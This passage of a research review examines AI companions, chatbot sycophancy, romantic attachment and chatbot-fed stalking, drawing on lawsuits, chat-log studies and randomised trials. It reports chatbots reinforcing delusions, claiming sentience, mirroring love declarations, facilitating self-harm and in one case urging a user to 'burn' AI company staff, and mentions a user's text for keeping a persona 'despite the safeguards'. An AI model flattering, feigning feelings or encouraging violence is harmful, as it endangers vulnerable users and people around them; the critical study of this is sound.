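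Dadig's guilty plea establishes that he stalked these women, but not how much ChatGPT contributed. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* makes clear that the claim that it encouraged him comes from Dadig himself. He discussed ChatGPT's help on his podcast, so he probably didn't invent it as a legal defence, though he may have exaggerated for his audience. Advice to look for a partner at a gym would be harmless for most people. If ChatGPT also told him that the people who objected to him were proof of his importance, that was much worse, because it gave him a reason to ignore every refusal.

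He doesn't fit just one of Mullen's types. His approaches to women he barely knew, and his habit of starting again elsewhere, are typical of an incompetent suitor, but his threats look more like those of a resentful stalker. No one has reported that he was in love with ChatGPT, so his case is evidence about sycophancy towards a man pursuing real women, and only indirectly about romantic attachment to AI.

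### Other chatbot-fed fixations

In April 2026 a Californian woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. Her complaint, summarised in The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, alleges that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions for months. He allegedly used it to write fake psychological reports, which he sent to people she knew. By her account, OpenAI's automated checks had linked him to "mass casualty weapons" and blocked him, but an employee later restored his access. The complaint says OpenAI received at least three warnings about him. It also accuses the company of failing to warn the people named in his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts.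 None of the reports mentions a court ruling on her allegations.

Jane Doe's complaint combines two problems that need different remedies: a chatbot agreeing with a deluded man about his former girlfriend, and the chatbot helping him write documents to use against her. He might have wanted those documents even if it had disagreed with his theories. London Metropolitan University's *AI and smart devices creating new stalking dangers authorities can't handle* is about the second problem. In it, an expert on stalking says perpetrators increasingly use AI to gather information, create fake content and automate harassment. They could do this even with a chatbot that never flattered anyone.

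In a Florida case, OpenAI alerted the FBI after Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former financial analyst, used ChatGPT to plan the kidnapping, sexual assault and murder of his former girlfriend, according to *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026). *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports his guilty plea. He received eight years' probation. People tell chatbots things they would hide from friends, so a company can sometimes see a danger before anyone else.

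The news site Futurism says it has identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person, with results including domestic abuse, harassment and stalking. Ten cases are enough to show that Dadig's was not an isolated one. But journalists were looking for such stories, and more than a million people are stalked every year in the United States alone, so many stalkers will have used a chatbot for something. To find out whether chatbots make stalking worse, researchers would have to compare stalkers who confided in one with similar stalkers who didn't.

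### Which risk factors carry over

Underwood's briefing also lists signs of a higher risk of violence or persistence. Besides threats, they include attempts to approach the victim, a history of violence or stalking, mental health difficulties, substance misuse, unavoidable contact (for example, through shared children), breaking into the victim's home, and mounting losses in the stalker's life.

Most of these apply unchanged if the user is fixated on a human being. Threats against a former girlfriend are alarming whether a man makes them to a friend or to a persona. Mounting losses are relevant even without a human target, because losing a job or a marriage over a companion is also a sign of harmful attachment. Approach has a rough counterpart when the user sets out to find the persona in the physical world, as Wongbandue did and Gavalas allegedly did. Wongbandue's journey endangered only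 himself, but Gavalas's trip to the airport could have hurt other people. The news site Court Watch describes it as a failed attack meant to free his AI "wife".

The SAM's perpetrator factors describe the user, so an assessor could rate them for someone in love with a chatbot. In the British Columbia results, anger and lack of remorse predicted new stalking over five, ten and twenty years, and obsession did so over five and ten, which suggests taking these factors most seriously. The perpetrator's distress did not predict new stalking. A companion company that screened only for unhappy users might find people who need help, but their unhappiness would give it no reason to think them dangerous to others.

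With one exception, the victim factors have no counterpart when the beloved is software. A persona has no dependants, no unsafe home and no distress, which is a serious loss because the victim's distress was the strongest single predictor in the study. The exception is "inconsistent behaviour towards the perpetrator", which predicted new stalking over five and ten years. Chatbots can also be inconsistent. Sarai told Chail that it was a robot and a day later that their love was real. Whether mixed signals from a chatbot have the same effect as those from a person is unknown.

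The largest gap is that neither instrument was designed for a stalker who confides in an AI companion that is available at any hour, agrees with him, and can look up an address. The SAM lets assessors add factors specific to a case, so a clinician could already ask to see the chats, but there are no data on how much weight to give them.

No instrument appears to have been validated for attachment to AI, and existing results can't simply be applied to it. Coupland and colleagues studied people who had already stalked someone, and nearly half of them did it again. The share of people in love with a chatbot who will ever stalk anyone is unknown but presumably tiny. If it were one in 10,000, then even in a group whose scores correctly indicated nine times that risk, more than 99.9% would never stalk anyone.

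## What chat logs and user forums show

An assessor judging whether a chatbot has fed someone's fixation would want to read the chats. Surveys can't replace them, because people forget what they typed or prefer not to say. Researchers now have more direct evidence, because some users have handed over their complete chat histories, and many more describe their AI partners on Reddit or post screenshots of their conversations.

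### Nineteen users who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers invited volunteers through a survey advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories.

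All 19 logs contain delusional content because the team left out any that showed no sign of it. The team also left out logs that weren't in English or were hard to process.

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One user accounts for 31% of the messages and three users for 57%, so statistics pooled across messages mostly reflect a few people. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o 81% of the time. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with newer models that may behave differently.

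About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. The chatbot's supposed sentience was a major theme in about half of the logs. One user began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot played. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

### How the researchers coded the messages

Moore and colleagues read through the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something that a message might contain:

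| Group | Chatbot's messages | User's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Summarises what the user said; praises or encourages; dismisses counterevidence; says others admire the user; finds grand significance; claims a unique connection | None |
| Relationship | Romantic interest; platonic affinity | Romantic interest; platonic affinity |
| Delusion | Claims or implies sentience; misrepresents its abilities; metaphysical themes; endorses a delusion | Treats the chatbot as sentient; treats it as a person; metaphysical themes; endorses a delusion |
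| Mental health | None | Isolation; a psychiatric diagnosis |
| Harm | Discourages self-harm, facilitates it, or acknowledges the feelings behind it; the same three for violence | Suicidal thoughts; violent thoughts |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then scored how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. Most codes counted as present at a score of 7 or above, but the codes about harm required at least 9.

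To check Gemini's work, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. Gemini's agreement with the majority of the human raters was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That isn't very high, but the humans didn't agree much better with each other (0.613 on a related measure). Nearly all of Gemini's errors were false alarms. The human majority confirmed 183 of the 299 labels Gemini applied in this test, and Gemini missed only eight that the humans would have applied. Many of the study's counts are therefore probably too high.

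Gemini was much better at applying some codes than others. Its kappa was about 0.9 for romantic interest from the chatbot and for sentience claims, 0.6 for romantic interest from the user, and only 0.3 for chatbots facilitating violence. Each figure is based on just 20 messages, but the findings on romantic interest are probably more reliable than those on violence.

### Love and sentience claims

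All 19 logs contained at least one message in which the user expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. Elsewhere in the paper, Moore and colleagues count 15 such users, apparently including only those with at least five romantic messages. The lower number is more informative, since a single flagged message among thousands could be a false alarm or a joke. Even 15 probably overstates how many users had a lasting romantic attachment. Only five of the paper's 19 log summaries mention love, romance or sexual role play.

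The chatbots sent more romantic messages than the users did (45,086 versus 24,678). They also claimed or implied sentience in all but one of the logs, and in 21% of their messages to the average participant.

In the best-known result, Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The caption to their chart calls these numbers odds ratios, which means the probabilities rose by less than those multiples. Romantic messages from chatbots made up about 12% of all messages. If they were spread evenly, any three messages would have about a 31% chance of including one, and multiplying that chance by 7.4 would put it above 100%. An odds ratio of 7.4 would raise it to about 77%, or two and a half times as high. By the same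 rough calculation, the chance of a sentience claim about doubles, from 34% to 67%.

The two codes also overlap. The sentience code covers emotions that the chatbot attributes to itself, and its instructions to Gemini included "I love you" as an example. A chatbot that returned a user's "I love you" could therefore count as both expressing romantic interest and claiming sentience. This definition is reasonable, because professing love implies having feelings, but it means that the two kinds of message must occur together to some extent. Researchers would have to count bolder claims, such as being self-aware, separately to find out whether romance also leads chatbots to make them.

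Romantic messages were also linked to long conversations. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a sentience claim, it was more than 50% longer. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came, but the result still doesn't show that romance kept people talking. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, and one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50, regardless of content. The result therefore mainly shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. Romance could be the reason people stay, but people might also keep a romance in one long thread so that the persona remembers it, and open new threads for unrelated questions.

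After expressing romantic interest, users were less likely than usual to voice a delusion (an odds ratio of 0.4). Moore and colleagues noticed that some users treated the chatbot as a friend and fellow scientist with whom they made fantastic discoveries, while others had a romantic or erotic relationship with it. The lower odds are partly due to the coding rules, which excluded sexual role play from the delusion code unless the user explicitly endorsed a delusion. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a declaration of love as a symptom, even in a sample where everyone had shown signs of delusion.

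### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings after 66% of the suicidal messages and discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help after 56%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%.

Chatbots handled violent thoughts worse, discouraging violence in only 17% of cases and encouraging it in 33%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement too, which may be an error. Either figure for encouragement could be too high, because human raters confirmed only three of the ten test messages that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence. The messages also came from very few people, with only two users sending five or more violent messages and three sending five or more suicidal ones.

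At least one user in love with a chatbot has threatened an AI company's staff. He believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there or die trying. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her. It told him that if he still wanted to burn them after that, he should do it "with her beside you". The summary of one log, possibly the same one, describes a user who was in love with the chatbot, believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and concluded that its employees had to die. That user died by suicide.

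Gemini classified messages almost one at a time and still found sentience claims in 18 of the 19 logs. A similar check would have flagged nearly all of these users at some point, which is some evidence against the argument that checks on single messages can't detect harm that builds up slowly. But such a check might also flag many contented users, and Moore and colleagues warn that their codes can't distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

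### Is there a feedback loop?

These findings suggest a feedback loop. A user tells the chatbot "I love you", and the chatbot says it back and describes its feelings. The user takes this as evidence that someone is there, grows more attached, and says so, and the chatbot replies even more warmly.

The logs give good evidence that chatbots tend to declare love after a user does. The evidence that the chatbot's declaration then affects the user's feelings is thinner, because the 7.4 and 3.9 figures both measure what follows a user's message. One user, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love after it wrote love letters. That fits the loop, but it is a single case. Language models tend to continue in the tone of the conversation, so a chatbot would often return a declaration of love even if its answer had no effect on how the user felt.

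Flirting and talk of consciousness could also have a common cause, rather than one causing the other. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted that text into many conversations. The text described the persona as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed", which could lead to both flirting and talk of consciousness.

The baseline is also a problem. Moore and colleagues compared the messages after a declaration of love with the average for the whole collection, which includes long discussions of physics and several users who hardly flirted. Two hours into a love scene, the chatbot's next message will probably be romantic whatever the user has just typed. A fairer test would compare the chatbot's messages just before and just after the user's first declaration in the same conversation.

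Even a proven loop might not be what harmed these people. Moore and colleagues had no contented users to compare them with, and if contented users' logs contained the same loop just as often, researchers would have to look for another cause.

### Mirroring in ordinary users' chats

*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) analysed more than 17,000 chats with companions such as Replika and Character.AI, taken from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit. It did not select the chats for harm. Software scored each message for eight emotions, including anger, sadness, joy and love.

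When a user's message strongly expressed an emotion, the chatbot's reply tended to show more of that emotion than its messages in that conversation usually did. The association was weak (0.23, where 1 would be perfect). Chatbots also tended to respond to sadness with more optimism. Over whole conversations, they showed more love and optimism than users did, and less anger and disgust, though the differences were small.

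Chatbots return affection, and add a little, even with users who have not reported any harm. The first half of the loop therefore looks like normal behaviour for a companion rather than a malfunction that affected only a few users. If so, whether someone comes to harm probably depends partly on their state of mind, or on how far the chatbot goes beyond affection. *Illusions of Intimacy* can't settle this, because it measured the emotions in the text and not what happened to users afterwards.

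The paper uses the term "emotional sycophancy" for chatbots mirroring or validating feelings they should question. As evidence, it reports that chatbots played along with 60–70% of users' sexual and violent messages and refused or deflected fewer than 10%. But role play with characters from games and anime was one of the two main topics, and a companion that joins in a fictional sword fight is not encouraging violence. The labels from the model that sorted these replies also matched those of human raters only 61% of the time. Moore and colleagues' figures on violence are lower but more worrying, because they exclude fiction and role play.

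### What forum members report

Forum posts show how people describe their own relationships. Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI up to August 2025 and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to classify them. The model found no mention of harm in 71% of the posts. Emotional dependency or addiction appeared in 9.5%, confusion about reality in 4.6%, avoidance of real relationships in 4.3%, and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%. A second language model agreed only moderately with these labels, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

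These percentages count posts, not people, and a post that doesn't mention harm may still come from someone who was harmed. About a fifth of the discussion was about sharing pictures, and someone posting a portrait of herself with her AI boyfriend has no reason to mention that she is sleeping badly. Fewer than a third of the posts indicated whether the relationship had made the writer's life better or worse. Of those, about 83% described a net benefit and 10% a net harm. Reports of benefit still outnumber reports of harm, but the share reporting harm is about three times the share across all posts.

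Some members said that knowing how the software works made no difference to their feelings, or even strengthened them. One regularly asked a companion called Wren about the code behind Wren's answers, and said this "keeps me grounded" while deepening the love. A member whose borderline personality disorder made talking to people exhausting said that conversations with a companion left more energy for human friends. Another felt panic at the thought of losing a companion, and wrote that this might be emotional dependency but "I don't care".

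The posts suggest that either the user or the chatbot can start the loop. Some users work to get a declaration of love. One member proposed marriage to a companion, which refused, saying that a relationship between a human and an AI could never work. The member kept courting it until it agreed. Others advise newcomers to praise replies that feel emotionally real and complain about "sterile" ones. But another member described a companion that suddenly began pushing for flirtation and sex.

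### Romance and signs of addiction

In a larger study, *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether people find romantic companions the hardest to control. They gathered 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, most of them from r/replika, and used a language model to find 8,207 descriptions of an exchange with a companion and assign each companion one of ten roles. "Friend" (36%) and "romantic partner" (31%) were the most common, while "soulmate" made up less than 2%.

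The model then screened the exchanges for six signs of behavioural addiction, adapted from a framework by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. It found that the companion dominated the user's thoughts and behaviour in 32% of exchanges with soulmates and 29% of those with romantic partners. The most common sign overall was using the companion to change one's mood, which appeared in 38% of exchanges with romantic partners. Disruption to work, goals or relationships, which is closer to actual harm, was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

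If these results are right, a safety team that looked only at romance would miss much of the disruption. But the study's criteria for signs of addiction are very easy to meet. One user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was left "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs, though anyone with a new boyfriend could react the same way. They also relabelled one of Griffiths' signs, tolerance, as "attachment to chatbot". In addiction research, tolerance means needing more and more of something to get the same effect, which someone with a strong but stable attachment might never experience. The result for coaches may partly reflect what people write about, since a post about a coach is more likely to mention work and goals.

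### What the logs and the posts leave out

Chat logs show exactly what the chatbot wrote but very little of the user's life. A timestamp can show that someone was chatting at four in the morning, but not whether they missed work the next day. Forum posts describe more of the user's life but show little of what the chatbot wrote. A member may write that her husband is happy with the arrangement, but readers can't see what her companion says about him.

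The logs come only from users who reported harm, and the forum attracts few people with bad experiences, so averaging their rates of harm (100% and 3%) wouldn't give the true rate.

People who are certain that a conscious being loves them, and are happy about it, are probably missing from both the chat logs and the forum. They wouldn't volunteer for a study of people harmed by chatbots, and the forum bans talk of AI sentience, so their belief wouldn't appear in its posts. Some might be in Moore and colleagues' sample because a relative sent in the logs, as some families did, but otherwise neither source would include them until something went wrong.

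To fill these gaps, researchers would need complete logs from people with AI partners, whatever the outcome, along with reports on how those people and their families were doing. AI companies already hold the logs and have published estimates of how many users show signs of distress. Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymised cases with independent researchers, including borderline ones in which the conversations looked worrying but nobody reported harm.

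## Experiments that vary how a chatbot behaves

Researchers can see in chat logs that a chatbot returned a user's declaration of love, but not how the user would have felt if it hadn't. To find out, they randomly assign people to chatbots that behave differently and compare the groups afterwards. Random assignment spreads people who are lonely, ill or in failing marriages roughly evenly across the groups, so a difference too large to be chance probably comes from the chatbot's behavior.

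In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour. The experiment tests whether behaviour that people enjoy at first makes them more attached without making them better off, which is part of the warning about social reward hacking in another paper led by Hannah Rose Kirk.

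### A dial for relationship-seeking

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running. This changes the activations from *h* to *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and λ is a multiplier. When λ is zero, the model behaves as usual. A positive value strengthens the chosen trait, and a negative value weakens it.

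To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues compiled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. In the relationship-seeking replies, the chatbot joked, simulated emotion, claimed lived experience, disclosed more over time and showed investment in the user. They then trained the vector until adding it made Meta's Llama 3.1 more likely to write the relationship-seeking reply, and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely. The trial used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

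The trial steered its chatbots instead of simply telling them to be warm or cold, because participants can undo an instruction. In a simulation, users asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to talk like a close friend or more like a tool. Chatbots that had only been given instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered chatbots moved by less than a quarter of a point, though the simulation used slightly stronger steering than the trial did.

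The dial changed sycophancy as well as warmth. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but its warmer chatbots were probably more sycophantic too, so its results can't show how much of the effect came from professed feelings and how much from flattery.

### The four-week trial

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, and assigned each to one setting. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half debated government policy. Half of all participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

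The main comparison is between the two warm settings (0.5 and 1) and the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). On scales from 0 to 100, the warm chatbots differed from the cold ones as follows:

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.34 |
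| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |

These results are good evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour causes at least mild attachment. The differences are modest, and participants on average still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. But participants used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, and most had no particular reason to want one.

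### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same gap between liking and wanting in their participants.

After the first conversation, people rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. The group using warm chatbots rated them 0.17 points lower each session, while the group using cold ones rated them 0.19 points higher.

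The researchers measured wanting mainly by separation distress, using the question about sadness at the end of each week. It rose in all groups, with sadness increasing by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer chatbots. The feeling of being understood declined in all groups, also faster with warmer chatbots. Novelty wears off in good human relationships too, but the sense of being understood normally deepens.

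Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a small paid job that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Everyone earned the same rate, so losing the job can't explain why users of warm chatbots were sadder, but it could explain part of the increase over time. Even in the last session, participants found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones, so they had not ended up craving something they disliked.

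The separation matters for training because developers usually collect ratings of single conversations. A developer who compared these chatbots after one conversation would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold and would learn nothing about sadness at parting. Collecting ratings after a month would help only partly, since the warm chatbots would still be rated higher. To avoid training a chatbot towards attachment, the developer would have to measure attachment separately and decide how much to accept.

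Kirk and colleagues also found that for 23% of individual participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot rose over the month while liking for it fell, which they call a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot to people who debated policy with a cold one. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because the classification used only the direction of each change and not its size. Someone who became slightly sadder at parting and liked the chatbot slightly less would count.

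### The strongest dose was not the most attractive

People were most attached to the chatbot at the moderate setting of 0.5, where they also found it most engaging and were keenest on future AI companionship. At the maximum setting, they liked it less and were less attached. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

If that holds for commercial products, a company that toned down a gushing persona might make it more attractive, and so increase attachment. But the trial recruited members of the general public and didn't separately recruit people seeking romance, who may well prefer a more gushing persona.

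Kirk and colleagues measured where ordinary chatbots fall on the dial by giving 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a setting of 0.28, which Kirk and colleagues describe as closest to 0.5, the setting with the greatest pull. But 0.28 is only slightly closer to 0.5 than to zero, and one reply to each prompt doesn't show how a model behaves after weeks of conversation. Developers have released many models since, and the trend may not have continued.

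### Saying goodbye, memory and beliefs about consciousness

Because people may misreport their feelings, Kirk and colleagues also tested their behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time without extra pay. Still, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left immediately (65.6 against 35.9).

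The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the single-session study. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences could have contributed. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate setting but also fairly common at the coldest, and on average the rates for warm and cold chatbots didn't differ significantly. People evidently say goodbye for several reasons, including politeness and curiosity. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 3.5% or fewer at the other settings.

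Participants easily noticed whether their chatbot remembered them, but memory made no difference to how engaging or likeable they found it, though it made them slightly more likely to see it as a friend. Among chatbots without memory, warm ones seemed more personalised than cold ones, so warmth may give users some of the feeling of being remembered. Four weeks of short chats is a mild test of memory, because someone who has told a persona about their childhood, divorce and daily work for two years has much more to lose if it forgets.

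The trial also changed what people believed about AI in general. Participants with warm chatbots were 11 points more inclined to say that AI assistants seem conscious, and about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious or has feelings. A single session had no detectable effect on the second belief a month later. Most participants still thought AI wasn't conscious, and a shift of 5 points on a 100-point scale falls far short of delusion. But it suggests that chatbots' behaviour can influence the beliefs some users bring to a romance, which is one half of the feedback loop for which the chat logs gave little evidence.

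### No discernible benefit to well-being

People felt a little better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups scored the same on emotional health and differed by only 0.04 standard deviations on social health, which could be chance.

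The result counts against both the claim that warm chatbots make people happier and the claim that they make people lonelier. With this many participants, an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction would probably have shown up.

People who spent the month discussing their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. Compared with the single-session group, the policy debaters had improved and those who discussed their feelings had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit more than direct harm, although this comparison was also not randomised.

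In an earlier trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

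*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, found less loneliness, dependence and problematic use among voice users than among text users who had spent the same amount of time chatting. Among people who were already highly dependent after the first week, those who used the engaging voice also became less dependent than those who used text. For Jonathan Gavalas, by contrast, voice seems to have created a stronger bond than text. The type of conversation made only small differences in the study.

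The finding about voice is weaker because it compares people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time. The researchers assigned people to voice or text, but the participants decided how long to talk. If an engaging voice kept some of them talking longer, comparing only people with equal hours would leave out part of its effect. Letting participants choose their hours also complicates the trial's best-known result, that people who used the chatbot more were worse off at the end. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were having a bad month may have used it more.

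### Flattery without extra warmth

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* isolates sycophancy better than the steering vector could. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no chatbot. All three versions had the same instructions on tone and conversational style and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

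By the end, users of the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. The effects were no stronger in people with few social ties. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions briefly, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.

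So agreement alone can make a chatbot a stronger rival to friends and family, which supports the sceptical view that attachment is a by-product of sycophancy. But the trial doesn't show that agreement is the whole explanation, because no participant had a chatbot that professed affection and also disagreed with them when it should. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, affection and sycophancy probably increased together.

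### Trials of companions

General assistants may not have the same effects as products sold as companions. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, Replika had made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

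Some participants did report an effect. Those who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. That impact could be helpful or harmful, because for this finding the researchers measured how far each answer was from neutral in either direction. They didn't assign anyone to see Replika as human-like, so this part of the study is open to the same doubts as a survey.

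A companion may also do less for loneliness than a stranger would. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues with nearly 300 first-semester students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, others chatted daily with a very supportive AI companion, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became measurably less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal.

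Chatbots designed to improve mental health have done better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students with access to one became less lonely over a semester than other students did, though the difference was tiny. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a therapeutic chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Anxiety fell in the Kai group and rose in the other two. Very lonely students used Kai about twice as much as those who were not lonely, and improved more.

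The students who became heavy users of Kai were lonely, anxious about relationships and short of support, like the people who seem most likely to become attached to a companion. With Kai, heavy use was associated with improvement. But Kai taught techniques from established therapies, and clinicians reviewed conversations that its software flagged as risky, so its results can't be used to defend a romantic persona. They do show that a lonely person's heavy use of a chatbot isn't necessarily a bad sign.

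### Time taken from other people

Researchers can also measure a chatbot's effect by taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension to block the main services. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Their general mood didn't improve. They were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended.

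Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the topics in their chats were relationships or personal reflection. Some reported asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. A chatbot can therefore reduce contact with people even when the user has no emotional bond with it, so if a study finds that companion users see less of their friends, love may not be the reason.

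The effect is small, and there are reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. About a fifth of those who completed the two weeks used AI at least once when they weren't supposed to. The trial also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude most people in love with a persona.

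The evidence of lost time is weaker for companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being, but a predictive link is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. *Love, Actually?*, a 2026 experiment by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues, directly examines AI companions and real-life romantic relationships. According to Chen and Hiniker's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), it found that some groups of users lost time and energy for human relationships. This finding is the closest to the worry about neglected partners, but it needs replication before anyone relies on it, because the more groups a study compares, the more likely it is that one will differ by chance.

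### Why trials could miss the serious cases

Most of these trials assigned participants a few minutes of chatbot use a day for a few weeks, much less than Gavalas or some of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees spent with their chatbots. An effect that is small at ten minutes a day might grow steadily with use, level off, or appear only above some threshold, and trials that keep everyone to short sessions can't distinguish between these possibilities.

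Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial were mostly healthy volunteers who were paid to take part, knew they were in a study and could report harm by pressing a button. Each setting had about 400 people. If a warm chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 1,000, the two warm groups together would have about a 45% chance of containing no case at all. The trial could therefore find no average harm even if warm chatbots posed a danger that would matter a great deal among millions of users.

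Sadness at parting is also a limited measure of attachment, because it covers only one of the four behaviours psychologists look for, and a person can be sad that a pleasant routine is ending without being attached to anyone. The measure of reliance adds some evidence that people sought comfort from the chatbot, but whether it gave them the confidence to deal with the rest of their lives remains untested.

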